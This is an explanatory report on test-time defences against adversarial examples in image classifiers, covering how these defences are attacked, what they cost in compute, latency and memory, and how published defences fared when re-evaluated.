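# Robustness and inference cost in test-time defences that run iterative optimisation

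## What is a test-time defence that runs optimisation?

A test-time defence runs whenever a trained machine-learning model receives an input, to stop hostile inputs from fooling the model. The iterative defences covered here take a series of steps, sometimes dozens, to clean the input or adjust the model before the model answers. An ordinary image classifier evaluates its network once to label an image, but a classifier with such a defence may evaluate that network, or a second one, many times. Most of the evidence on whether this extra computation makes models harder to fool comes from image classification.

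### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The hostile inputs are adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for images with a change that is too small for a person to see but alters a network's prediction. An attacker searches for this change rather than adding random noise. Many of the images also caused errors in other networks with different architectures or training data, so an attacker can prepare an image on one model and use it against another.

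Take a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a loss $L$ that grows as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. The attacker wants the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The attack succeeds when $y$ is no longer the top-scoring class for $x+\delta$. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most work uses $p=\infty$, which limits the change at each pixel separately. With a budget of 8/255, for example, the attacker may shift each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum.

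The budget exists to keep the correct answer fixed, since an attacker with no limit could swap the image for a different one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a widely used leaderboard of robust models, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers need not respect such limits, but defend the convention, arguing that a model that fails under small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

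Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size (the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks), so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss some adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

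The error can be large. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested 49 published models with a stronger set of attacks and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of them. Certification methods give a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy, but it is usually far below the accuracy measured under attack.

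### Adversarial training, the static alternative

The main rival to test-time defence is adversarial training: show the model adversarial examples while it is still learning. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tried this early on, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form,

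$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximisation is the attack from above. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the attacked images. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, each training update needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. *NADD* (2026), a recent paper on purification, still lists this expense as an obstacle on datasets the size of ImageNet.

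Adversarial training requires extra computation only once, during training. Afterwards the model is static: its parameters stay fixed, it doesn't modify its inputs, and a query takes as much computation as on any network of the same size. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unperturbed images. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classifies about 87% of them correctly, against 95% for the conventionally trained network in Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. When Croce and Hein re-tested the Mądry model, its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 44%. By 2021 the best static entry on *RobustBench* had reached 66.6%, using extra training data. A test-time defence has to improve on figures like these, and many such defences start from an adversarially trained model and try to improve it.

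### Purification and model adaptation

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, sort the field by what the defence changes.

Purification changes the input. The "anti-adversary" defence, an example from their survey, takes two gradient steps on the image to raise the classifier's confidence in its initial prediction, then classifies the result.

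Model adaptation changes the model's parameters or internal activations rather than the input. The most historically important example is Dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation, which Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*. For each batch of inputs, Dent takes gradient steps on the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers. These steps lower the entropy of the predictions, which makes the model more confident. It then resets the parameters before the next batch. The two categories can overlap, since one version of Dent also tunes a blur on the input.

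All nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined are iterative, and those that use gradient descent take between one and 40 steps. Seven of the nine also need an auxiliary network besides the classifier, such as a generative model or a detector of perturbed images. Three involve randomness, and one uses a store of additional images. Each of these additions complicates an attack, and most also increase the computation needed at inference.

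"Optimisation" is meant loosely here. The iterative procedure may be gradient descent on an explicit objective, a numerical solver for a differential equation, or the sampling process of a generative model. As an example of the second kind, one defence in the survey inserts a layer whose output is the solution of a differential equation, which the solver approaches step by step. As an example of the third, the defender in one purifier from the survey adds noise to the image and then applies ten small denoising updates, each using a network that estimates the direction towards a more natural-looking picture. Diffusion models extend this idea by turning noise into images through a long series of denoising steps.

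This report includes samplers of this kind because, like the other defences, they need at least one more network evaluation at every step and cannot start a step until the previous one has finished. They do not always minimise an objective in the strict sense, but the distinction between sampling and optimisation is not sharp, and *TARO* (2026) explicitly recasts diffusion purification as optimisation at test time. The scope excludes one-shot treatments such as JPEG compression and random resizing.

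### How researchers attack these defences

Four techniques recur throughout the literature.

**PGD**, projected gradient descent, is the basic attack. From a random starting point within the budget it repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t}), y))\big),$$

which moves every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, after which the projection $\Pi$ clips the image back into the permitted range. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Several purification methods run PGD themselves, with an objective meant to undo the attacker's work.

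**AutoAttack**, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks in sequence and needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, a third uses gradients to look for the smallest successful perturbation, and the last is a random search that needs only the model's output scores. AutoAttack was designed for static models and can give misleading results on other models. By default, it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. Croce and colleagues point out that a researcher who runs it on a robust static model and then passes the output to the defended version is therefore testing the defence mostly on clean images.

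**BPDA** (backward pass differentiable approximation) is a way to attack a defence that is hard to differentiate. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass and substitutes a simple function for it when computing gradients. For purification, the obvious substitute is the identity, because a purified image should look much like the original. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA on PixelDefend, an early purifier with a generative model, and reduced its robust accuracy to 9%. The PixelDefend paper had reported 46% and had dismissed an attack through the whole procedure as impractical. The approximation can become weaker as the number of defence steps grows.

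**EOT** (expectation over transformation) is a method for attacking randomised defences. These defences give a different gradient on every run, so the attacker averages the gradients from several runs. Athalye and colleagues used ten runs per attack step to defeat a defence that randomly switched off neurons. The attacker's computation grows in proportion to the number of runs.

Attackers need such tools because a loop, written out step by step, amounts to a very deep network, and gradients passing through it tend to vanish or explode. PGD may then fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues named this failure "obfuscated gradients" and found it in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference; they broke six completely and one partially. *RobustBench* excludes defences with an optimisation loop because this problem prevents any standard attack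 from measuring their robustness reliably.

How robust a defence appears depends on how much the attacker knows about it. In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on the undefended model and submits it to the defended one. In a defence-aware attack, the attacker designs the perturbation with full knowledge of the defence, except for random numbers that the defender draws afresh. Researchers call this an "adaptive attack", which is easy to confuse with "adaptive defences". Carlini and colleagues consider defence-aware attacks the proper test, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable secret is public. They regard surviving defence-unaware attacks as a bare minimum and very weak evidence of robustness.

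Even defence-aware tests can be poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their own developers had tested with defence-aware attacks. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that this kind of testing cannot be automated. *TARO* reports that incorrect differentiation through optimisation-based purifiers still severely inflates robustness figures.

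### The case for moving last

Part of the motive for defending at inference, despite these difficulties, is that an attacker can reuse any mistake a static model makes. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate on ordinary images. An attacker who submits such images will find a misclassified one after about 50 attempts on average. With 10,000 queries, the attacker can then resubmit that image 9,950 times, for a total error rate of about 99.5%. Adversarial training does not help, because it does not lower the error rate on ordinary images. Goodfellow recommended models that keep changing after deployment.

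Wang and colleagues turned this into an argument about the order of play. The attacker has to commit to a perturbation, and only then does the defence respond to the input it has received. They call this the "last move advantage". The attacker's gradient is stale by the time it counts, because it describes the model as it was before the latest update. Adversarial training, by comparison, has to anticipate attacks in advance. (Dent does not really meet Goodfellow's worry, however. A defence that resets every time and uses no randomness will repeat its mistake when the same batch comes back.)

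The other attraction is that the defence can be added to an existing model without retraining it. Dent changes only the testing stage, so its developers could download public models and defend them as they were. This may be the stronger attraction for anyone who has a large classifier but no budget to retrain it.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, modelled attack and defence as a game in which the defender moves last. The attacker, who knows the base model, the training data and the adaptation rule, submits perturbed inputs. The defender adapts the model to those inputs, and a referee scores the adapted model on them. Only the defender's fresh randomness is hidden from the attacker, who can therefore run the adaptation rule privately beforehand to predict how the defender will respond to each perturbation.

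The attacker still faces a computational obstacle. Every change to the perturbation also changes the model it has to fool, so the attacker must solve one optimisation problem inside another. Chen and colleagues avoided this by searching for a single set of perturbed inputs that fools all the models the defence would produce from similar inputs. Wang and colleagues had reported that Dent added more than 20 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and that it still beat the static model under two defence-aware attacks of their own. Under Chen and colleagues' attack, the gain was less than 3 points.

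However, robust accuracy rose significantly against every attack Chen and colleagues tried when the defender adversarially retrained the model on each new batch with fresh private randomness. This suggests that moving last helps the defender mainly to the extent that the attacker cannot predict the move. Croce and colleagues also hope that a defender's extra computation might force the attacker to use even more. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected slowness as a form of security, arguing that a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

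## Why do extra steps at inference cost so much time and memory?

An attacker pays for an adversarial example once. A defender who runs an iterative procedure pays on every query, and since the defence usually can't tell which inputs are hostile, most of that expense goes on harmless ones. The size of the bill depends mainly on how many times the defence evaluates a network:

$$\text{work per query} \;\approx\; R \times S \times (F_g + B_g) \;+\; F_c .$$

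Here $S$ is the number of steps, $F_g$ and $B_g$ are the costs of one forward and one backward pass through the network that guides the steps, and $F_c$ is the cost of the final classification. $R$ is the number of replicates, because many defences run the whole procedure several times, on altered copies of the image or with fresh noise, and average the results or pick the best. If the defence classifies every replicate, the last term becomes $R \times F_c$. A purifier that only samples from a generative model never computes a gradient, so its $B_g$ is zero.

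Dividing by $F_c$ gives the expected slowdown, which is inference time with the defence divided by inference time without it. When the classifier guides its own defence and a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, the slowdown is $2RS+1$. Inference then takes 21 times as long with ten steps and one replicate, and 81 times as long with ten steps and four replicates.

### What a backward pass costs

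Consider one layer of a network, which multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $z = Wx$. In the backward pass the layer receives the gradient $g = \partial L/\partial z$ from the layer above, and there are two things to compute from it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top} g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,x^{\top}.$$

The gradient for $x$ goes on to the layer below, and the optimiser uses the gradient for $W$ to update the weights. Computing each gradient takes about as much arithmetic as the forward product $Wx$. Training needs both, so its backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The research group Epoch AI derived this 2:1 ratio for deep networks with large batches and roughly confirmed it with a profiler.

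A purifier changes the image but not the weights, so it can skip computing the weight gradient $g\,x^{\top}$ in every layer. Its backward pass should take about as much compute as one forward pass, and a full gradient step about as much as two forward passes instead of three.

Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, timed the input gradient and the weight gradient separately while training language models of 1.5 to 28 billion parameters. The input gradient took within 3% of the time of a forward pass, and the weight gradient added between a half and three quarters of a forward pass. Skipping the weight gradient therefore saves less than a third of the time of a full forward and backward pass. Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, timed a forward and backward pass on the image network ResNet-101 with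 a batch of 64 images. It took 0.45 seconds with all gradients and 0.37 seconds with the input gradient alone, a saving of 18%. On eight other image networks, the saving was between 8% and 23%.

The time and memory needed by a defence that adapts the model depend on which parameters it tunes. Dent changes only the scale and shift of normalisation layers. In Bhatia and Dangel's test, computing gradients for the normalisation layers alone also took 0.37 seconds, because the large convolution weights still needed no gradients. Tuning all the weights takes as much computation per image as training, and sometimes more, because training spreads each weight update over a large batch, while a defence that adapts to a single image needs a full update for that image. Epoch AI estimates that for fully connected layers at small batch sizes, the backward pass, including the weight update, takes up to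 three times as much computation as the forward pass.

### Steps wait for each other, replicates do not

Each step of an iterative defence needs the result of the previous one, so the steps must run in sequence. This affects both latency, the time one query takes, and throughput, the number of queries a system serves per second. Suppose a defence needs 41 sequential passes at 5 milliseconds each. One GPU (the type of processor that runs most neural networks) then takes about 0.2 seconds per query and, working on one query at a time, serves about five per second. Ten GPUs serve about fifty per second, but each user still waits 0.2 seconds. An operator with enough money can therefore fix throughput by buying more GPUs, but latency is much harder to reduce and may be the more important measure for a robot or a car.

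Replicates are independent, so a GPU can process them in parallel, but they still add time because they compete for the same processor. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) reports speeds for an image restoration method that averages a gradient over several samples at each denoising step. Going from one sample to five cut the speed from 2.5 to 1.3 steps per second, so each step took a little under twice as long.

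There is one real exception to the rule about chains. Shih, Belkhale and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel Sampling of Diffusion Models*, showed that a sampler can guess its future steps and correct the guesses together. Leaving out the noise, which the sampler can draw in advance, the image after $t$ steps is the starting image plus the sum of all the updates so far:

$$x_t = x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} s(x_i, i),$$

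where $s$ is the update that the network computes. The method fills in a guess for every $x_i$, evaluates $s$ at all of them in parallel, adds up the results to get better guesses, and repeats until the guesses stop changing. After $k$ rounds at least the first $k$ images are exactly right, so the procedure never needs more rounds than there are steps, and in practice it needs far fewer. A 1000-step image from the generator Stable Diffusion took 14.6 seconds instead of 50.0.

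Parallel sampling reduces latency but increases total computation. With eight GPUs, *ParaAnya* (2026), a later method of this type, reached a speed-up of up to 5.62 times over one GPU. Even at that speed-up, it uses about 1.4 times as much GPU time per image, so throughput per GPU falls by roughly 30%. *PCM* (2025) describes using more computation and energy to reduce latency as a limitation of all parallel inference methods. On a single GPU, *ParaLin++* (2026) reports that the method of Shih and colleagues often gives no speed-up or even slows sampling down, although the variant proposed in *ParaLin++* does run faster there.

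All of these experiments concern generation, not defence. The trick may also transfer badly to purifiers that use PGD. In their convergence argument, Shih and colleagues assume that a small change in the image changes the update only slightly, but PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which can flip from $-1$ to $+1$ after an arbitrarily small change.

### What the defender has to keep in memory

Memory limits how many images a GPU can process at once, so a defence that needs more memory also tends to have lower throughput. Ordinary classification needs little memory because the GPU can discard a layer's input once the layer has produced its output. Bhatia and Dangel demonstrated this on a stack of identical convolution layers whose outputs took 512 MiB each. Without gradients, peak memory stayed at about three times that size however many layers they stacked. When they computed gradients for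 all the weights, the peak rose by 512 MiB per layer, because the backward pass reuses activations, the intermediate values from the forward pass.

Computing the gradient for only the input image should take less memory than computing the weight gradients too. A layer passes back the product $W^{\top} g$, where $W$ is its weights and $g$ is the gradient from the next layer. This product does not contain the layer's input $x$, so a layer with frozen weights need not store it. But PyTorch, a standard neural network library, stored the inputs of convolution layers anyway in the version Bhatia and Dangel tested. ResNet-101 peaked at 7.83 GiB whether they computed all the gradients or only the one for the image. With the normalisation layers in training mode, their replacement layers reduced the image-only peak to 5.24 GiB with no loss of speed. The savings were larger in evaluation mode, the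 usual setting for a deployed classifier. There, the peak for MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, fell from 2.82 to 0.87 GiB. So part of the memory that gradient-based defences use is due to how the software is written, and a careful engineer could eliminate it.

The defender's peak also does not grow with the number of steps, because each step can discard its activations before the next one begins. (An attacker who differentiates through the entire loop does not have this luxury.)

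Tuning parameters takes extra memory for the optimiser's state. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter it tunes, one of the gradient and one of its square. These averages take little memory when a defence tunes only a few thousand scale and shift values, or a prompt, which is a short series of extra input vectors. If a defence tunes all the parameters of a 100-million-parameter model, they take 800 MB at four bytes per number. The defence must also store the gradients and a clean copy of the weights to restore after the query.

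The larger difficulty with tuning is often batching. A purifier can process 64 images together because they all pass through the same weights. If a defence adapts the weights separately to each image, the 64 images need 64 versions of the model, and the GPU can no longer process them in one large multiplication. Batching is still possible when the tuned part is small, but it requires special code, and a simple implementation may process one image at a time. Dent avoids the problem by adapting once to the whole batch, but the prediction for one user's image then depends on the images other users sent.

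A purifier that only samples stores no activations for a backward pass, so its memory use does not grow with depth, as in ordinary classification. It does need memory for a second network alongside the classifier, and this generative model may be much larger than the classifier.

Limited memory can force a change in the defence. One purifier that Croce and colleagues surveyed compares each image with the others in its batch. Its developers used batches of 512 across several GPUs, but Croce and colleagues had to cut the batch to 50 to run it on a single GPU, and they acknowledged that this might weaken the defence.

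### The hedge defence, step by step

The hedge defence is a good example for working through the arithmetic because it uses no network besides the classifier. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) began by observing that adversarial examples are themselves fragile. On one adversarially trained model, adding a little random noise to the attacked images cut the success rate of an attack called DeepFool from 41.85% to 34.52%. PGD examples were much more resistant to random noise, so Wu and colleagues looked for a more effective perturbation.

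Let $x'$ be the incoming image, which may or may not be adversarial, and let $C$ be the number of classes. The defence looks for

$$x_{\text{hed}} = \arg\max_{\|x''-x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon_d} \; \sum_{c=1}^{C} L(f(x''), c),$$

where $L(f(x''),c)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$. In other words, the defender attacks every class at once, including the correct one.

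The probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot all fall. The sum equals $C \cdot \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, f(x'')) + C\log C$, where $u$ gives every class the same probability and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from $u$. Maximising the sum therefore pushes the image away from places where the classifier is undecided.

The classifier could become confident in the wrong class. It is expected to tend towards the right one because adversarial training makes the loss flatter around the correct class than around the others. The false classes then have steeper slopes and dominate the gradient of the sum, so the steps mostly lower their scores. Wu and colleagues analysed a one-dimensional classifier with two classes and found that the defensive step moves the input back the way it came if the true class's score has the gentler slope, but further in the direction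 of the attack if it has the steeper one. They saw both outcomes on real images, where the defence corrected more predictions than it spoiled.

In practice the defence adds uniform random noise of up to 8/255 to the image and then repeats one PGD step 20 times:

1. Run the classifier on the current image and add up the losses for all classes (one forward pass).
2. Compute the gradient of that sum with respect to the image (one backward pass).
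3. Move every pixel by 4/255 in the direction that raises the sum.
4. Clip the result so that no pixel is more than 8/255 from the incoming image.

The classifier then labels the final image, which takes one more forward pass. The number of classes hardly affects the amount of computation, because the summed loss is a single number and needs only one backward pass.

That makes 21 forward and 20 backward passes. If both kinds take the same time, the defence should take 41 times as long as the undefended classifier, but Croce and colleagues measured 46 times. Computing full training gradients would have given about $21 + 2 \times 20 = 61$, so the measurement fits an input-only gradient much better. The difference between 41 and 46 would be explained by a backward pass that took 1.25 times as long as a forward pass, or by a small fixed overhead at each step.

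Wu and colleagues justify the extra computation by arguing that the defender needs only as much as the attacker, since both run similar procedures. This is true per image, but the defender must also run the defence on every harmless query. They also argue that the defence converges quickly, so a few steps are enough. Five steps would reduce the multiple to about 11. But their evidence for quick convergence comes from a single attack, computed on the undefended classifier, and Croce and colleagues found no clear gain in robustness even with all 20 steps.

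### Why pass counts and measured times diverge

The formula works well for the hedge defence but can be far off for others. The table uses pass counts and timings from Croce and colleagues. The third column gives the longest chain of passes that must run one after another, which follows from how each defence works.

| Defence | Passes per query | Longest chain | Measured multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
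| Closed-loop control (corrects activations at each layer) | 9 | 9 | 59× |
| AID-purifier (lowers a detector's suspicion score) | 21 | 21 | 40× |
| Hedge defence | 41 | 41 | 46× |
| Score-based purifier (ten noisy copies, ten denoising steps) | 210 | 21 | 176× |
| Label-consistency purifier (eleven budgets, five steps) | 221 | 11 | 518× |

The label-consistency purifier has the highest compute multiple but almost the shortest chain of sequential steps. It adjusts the image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it, and repeats this for eleven different limits on the adjustment. Because the eleven runs are independent, the purifier could in principle have lower latency than the hedge defence with enough parallel hardware, even though it does more than five times as much total work. Compute multiples alone are therefore not enough to compare the latency of the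 two defences.

Auxiliary networks account for some of the gaps between pass counts and running times. A pass through a detector or a generative model takes a different amount of work from a pass through the classifier, but the counts for AID-purifier and the score-based purifier add the two kinds together. AID-purifier's detector takes the classifier's intermediate activations as input, so each step must also run part of the classifier. The score-based purifier took less time than its pass count implies, either because its denoising network needed less compute than the classifier or because the ten copies shared the GPU efficiently.

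Work outside the networks also takes time. Closed-loop control compresses and reconstructs the activations at every layer, and the pass count excludes this work. The overhead probably made up a larger share of the running time in that test because the classifier was small and needed little computation.

How much a given defence slows inference also depends on the network and the hardware. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) timed the anti-adversary defence on four classifiers using the same type of GPU. Inference with the defence took about 5.5 times as long as the base model on the smallest network and 7.9 times as long on the largest. Without the defence, a 34-layer classifier took 0.86 milliseconds per image, while a 28-layer version of the same design took 0.38. Six extra layers don't add enough arithmetic to explain that gap, so the GPU must have run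 the two models differently in some way.

Running time often differs from what the operation count predicts, because a GPU rarely reaches its full speed. Epoch AI estimated that most network architectures use between 30% and 75% of a GPU's peak capacity, so two programs with the same number of operations could differ in running time by a factor of 2.5. Predicted and measured times agreed better at large batch sizes.

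Batch size can raise or lower a defence's slowdown relative to the undefended model. Processing one image at a time leaves much of the GPU idle, so extra replicates add little time until the batch is large enough to fill the GPU. Comparisons at equal batch size also somewhat understate the slowdown of gradient-based defences, because the undefended model doesn't need to store activations and could have handled a larger batch on the same GPU.

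The implementation can also waste computation. The public version of the anti-adversary defence makes an unnecessary forward pass, which is noticeable in a procedure with only two steps. If a programmer forgets to freeze the weights, the code may compute weight gradients that the defence never uses.

A slowdown multiple depends on how fast the classifier runs without the defence. A purifier that adds 10 milliseconds to every image would have a multiple of about 37 on the smallest classifier that Singh and colleagues timed, which takes 0.28 milliseconds per image, but only about 13 on their largest. A developer can therefore make a defence's slowdown look smaller by attaching it to a slower classifier. Comparing defences from different papers requires the absolute times, along with the classifier, GPU, image size and batch size.

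## Did the early gradient-based defences repay their cost?

Mostly they did not. The best evidence is an evaluation presented in July 2022 by Croce and colleagues, who attacked nine recent defences and the static model underneath each one. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. The table gives their main results, for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control).

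The cost multiple is the measured slowdown at inference. The reported accuracies come from the defences' developers, except the 34.5% for closed-loop control. Croce and colleagues obtained that figure when they tried to reproduce a test on which the developers had claimed 50%.

| Defence | Cost multiple | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured robust accuracy | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
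| Stable neural ODE (adds a differential-equation layer) | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| ATLD (one step to make the image look clean to a second network) | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Hedge defence | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control (at 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Score-based purifier | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
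| Contrastive reversal | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Label-consistency purifier | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The defence did not improve the robustness of any of the five static models that were already robust. All four gains were on static models with little or no robustness. Even with the largest gain, 33.7 points, the score-based purifier's accuracy under attack is below the 44% that the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues achieves with no extra computation at inference.

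Croce and colleagues ran several of these attacks on 1,000 images, so each resulting accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Losses of one or two points in the table, like those of the neural ODE and the hedge defence, are therefore compatible with no effect. AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is harder to attribute to sampling error.

Contrastive reversal's running time differs from its pass count in the same way as for closed-loop control and the label-consistency purifier. It runs 40 gradient steps on four altered copies of each image, or about 320 passes, but took 407 times as long as its static model.

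### Why the anti-adversary defence cannot correct a prediction

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, started from the observation that attackers lower a classifier's confidence in the true class. Their defence does the reverse. It reads off the classifier's current prediction $\hat y(x)$ and looks for a change to the image that makes the classifier more confident in it:

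$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta} L\big(f(x+\zeta),\, \hat y(x)\big), \qquad g(x) = f(x+\gamma).$$

The defence from Alfarra and colleagues takes two signed gradient steps of size 0.15 (about 38/255), each almost five times the attacker's whole budget. Alfarra and colleagues call the extra computation marginal, but Croce and colleagues found that the defence multiplies computation by 8.

The trouble is that the defender doesn't know the true class. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". The defence takes "dog" as its target and makes the classifier surer that the picture shows a dog. Once a class has more than half of the probability no other class can overtake it, so if the steps do their job, $g$ gives every image the same label as $f$. The decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, stays where it was. (Croce and colleagues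 saw rare exceptions from numerical error, which disappeared when they made the steps smaller.)

Alfarra and colleagues concede that any perturbation that fools the base classifier also fools the defended one. They conclude that the base classifier's robust accuracy is a lower bound on the defence's, but their argument gives an upper bound, because the defended classifier can't be more robust than the base if every successful attack carries over. AutoAttack reduced their best base classifier's accuracy to 60.5%, so the defended version's robust accuracy can't exceed 60.5% either, even if other attacks give a higher figure.

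The 79.2% came from running AutoAttack directly on the defended classifier. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score of the true class is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of that class. When the defence pushes $p_y$ close to 1, the gradient almost vanishes and no longer guides an attacker reliably. Attacks that only read the output scores are also weakened, because the scores barely move. Alfarra and colleagues found that robust accuracy kept rising as they increased the number of defence steps from one to five, and took this as support for the method. One would expect the same rise if each step flattened the loss a little more.

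They also prove a theorem about SimBA, an attack that tries a small step of size $\epsilon$ in a random direction and keeps it if the loss rises. The theorem assumes that the defence takes a step of size $\epsilon_g$ in the opposite direction, so the image moves by only $\epsilon - \epsilon_g$. If the defence's step is at least as large as the attacker's, the attack makes no progress. If the defence cancels half of each step, the attacker needs at most twice as many queries. The theorem describes only how long this particular search takes, not how many adversarial examples exist.

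Alfarra and colleagues reply that a fully informed attacker is the least realistic case, because many commercial services expose only a model's outputs. They suggest using resistance to black-box attacks, which only query the model, to break ties between models. Under a score-based attack with 10,000 queries, the defence raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7%.

This protection works only against attacks that read the scores. Croce and colleagues ran RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defence. Perturbations they computed on the static model lowered accuracy further, to 63.7% for both versions. A service could also hide the scores by returning only labels, which would not make every query eight times slower. Alfarra and colleagues had tried two label-only attacks, but on just 100 images.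 One of them left both versions at 86%, when accuracy on clean images was 88%. Croce and colleagues suspect that this attack was misconfigured or stopped too early.

### Purifying with a self-supervised task

A purifier needs a signal that can conflict with the classifier's current prediction. In *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) looked for one in self-supervised tasks, which need no labels. They trained a network to use the same internal features for classifying images and for an auxiliary task, such as reconstructing the image or predicting its rotation angle. They hoped that a perturbation that spoils the features for classification would also spoil them for the auxiliary task.

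At inference the defence, called SOAP, runs PGD in reverse and lowers the auxiliary loss:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{aux}}(x+\delta)),\; -\epsilon_{\text{pfy}},\; \epsilon_{\text{pfy}}\big).$$

The defender doesn't know how large the attacker's perturbation is, so SOAP tries a range of limits $\epsilon_{\text{pfy}}$ and keeps the smallest that minimises the loss. This search is the main reason for the factor of 518, because the version that did best on CIFAR-10 repeats the procedure for eleven limits. Shi and colleagues described the added computation as practically negligible per sample.

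That version is the label-consistency purifier in the table. Its auxiliary loss is the squared distance between the classifier's outputs for two altered copies of the image, $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \|f(a_1(x)) - f(a_2(x))\|_2^2 .$$

The reported 51.0% was the accuracy under FGSM, a one-step version of PGD, with perturbations computed on the undefended model. FGSM was often the strongest attack in the original tests, which should have been a warning. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then take more, so when PGD is weaker, something has usually gone wrong with the attack.

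Croce and colleagues used BPDA with a better substitute than the identity. Purification produces a series of images $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$. They averaged the gradient of the classification loss over these images, so that the attack pushed every image in the series towards the wrong class, not only the last. After 1,000 iterations, the defended model's robust accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 83.7% accuracy on clean images.

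The weakness seems to be the consistency loss itself. When a classifier gives the same wrong answer to both copies of an image, this loss is low and the purifier detects nothing to correct. An attacker who can produce consistent errors therefore beats the defence without having to counteract the optimisation.

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) used a contrastive loss in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*. This loss is low when altered copies of the same image have similar features and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. They showed that attacks on the classifier raise this loss even though the attacker does not target it. The defence takes 40 PGD steps to lower it.

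They also considered an attacker who knows about the defence, and argued that such an attacker faces a "lose-lose situation". To leave the defence nothing to correct, the attacker must keep the contrastive loss $L_s$ low while raising the classification loss $L_c$, which means maximising

$$L_c(x_a, y) - \lambda_s L_s(x_a).$$

A large $\lambda_s$ weakens the attack on the classifier by using perturbation budget on the second goal, while a small $\lambda_s$ means the defence can undo the damage.

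This argument has two gaps. First, setting $\lambda_s = 0$ gives back the ordinary attack, so an attacker who picks the best value can never do worse than one who ignores the defence. Croce and colleagues similarly object that Mao and colleagues' defence-aware attack was weaker than their defence-unaware ones, which suggests that the attack was poor. Second, an attacker only needs the image to stay misclassified after purification, whatever its contrastive loss, and BPDA aims directly at that misclassification.

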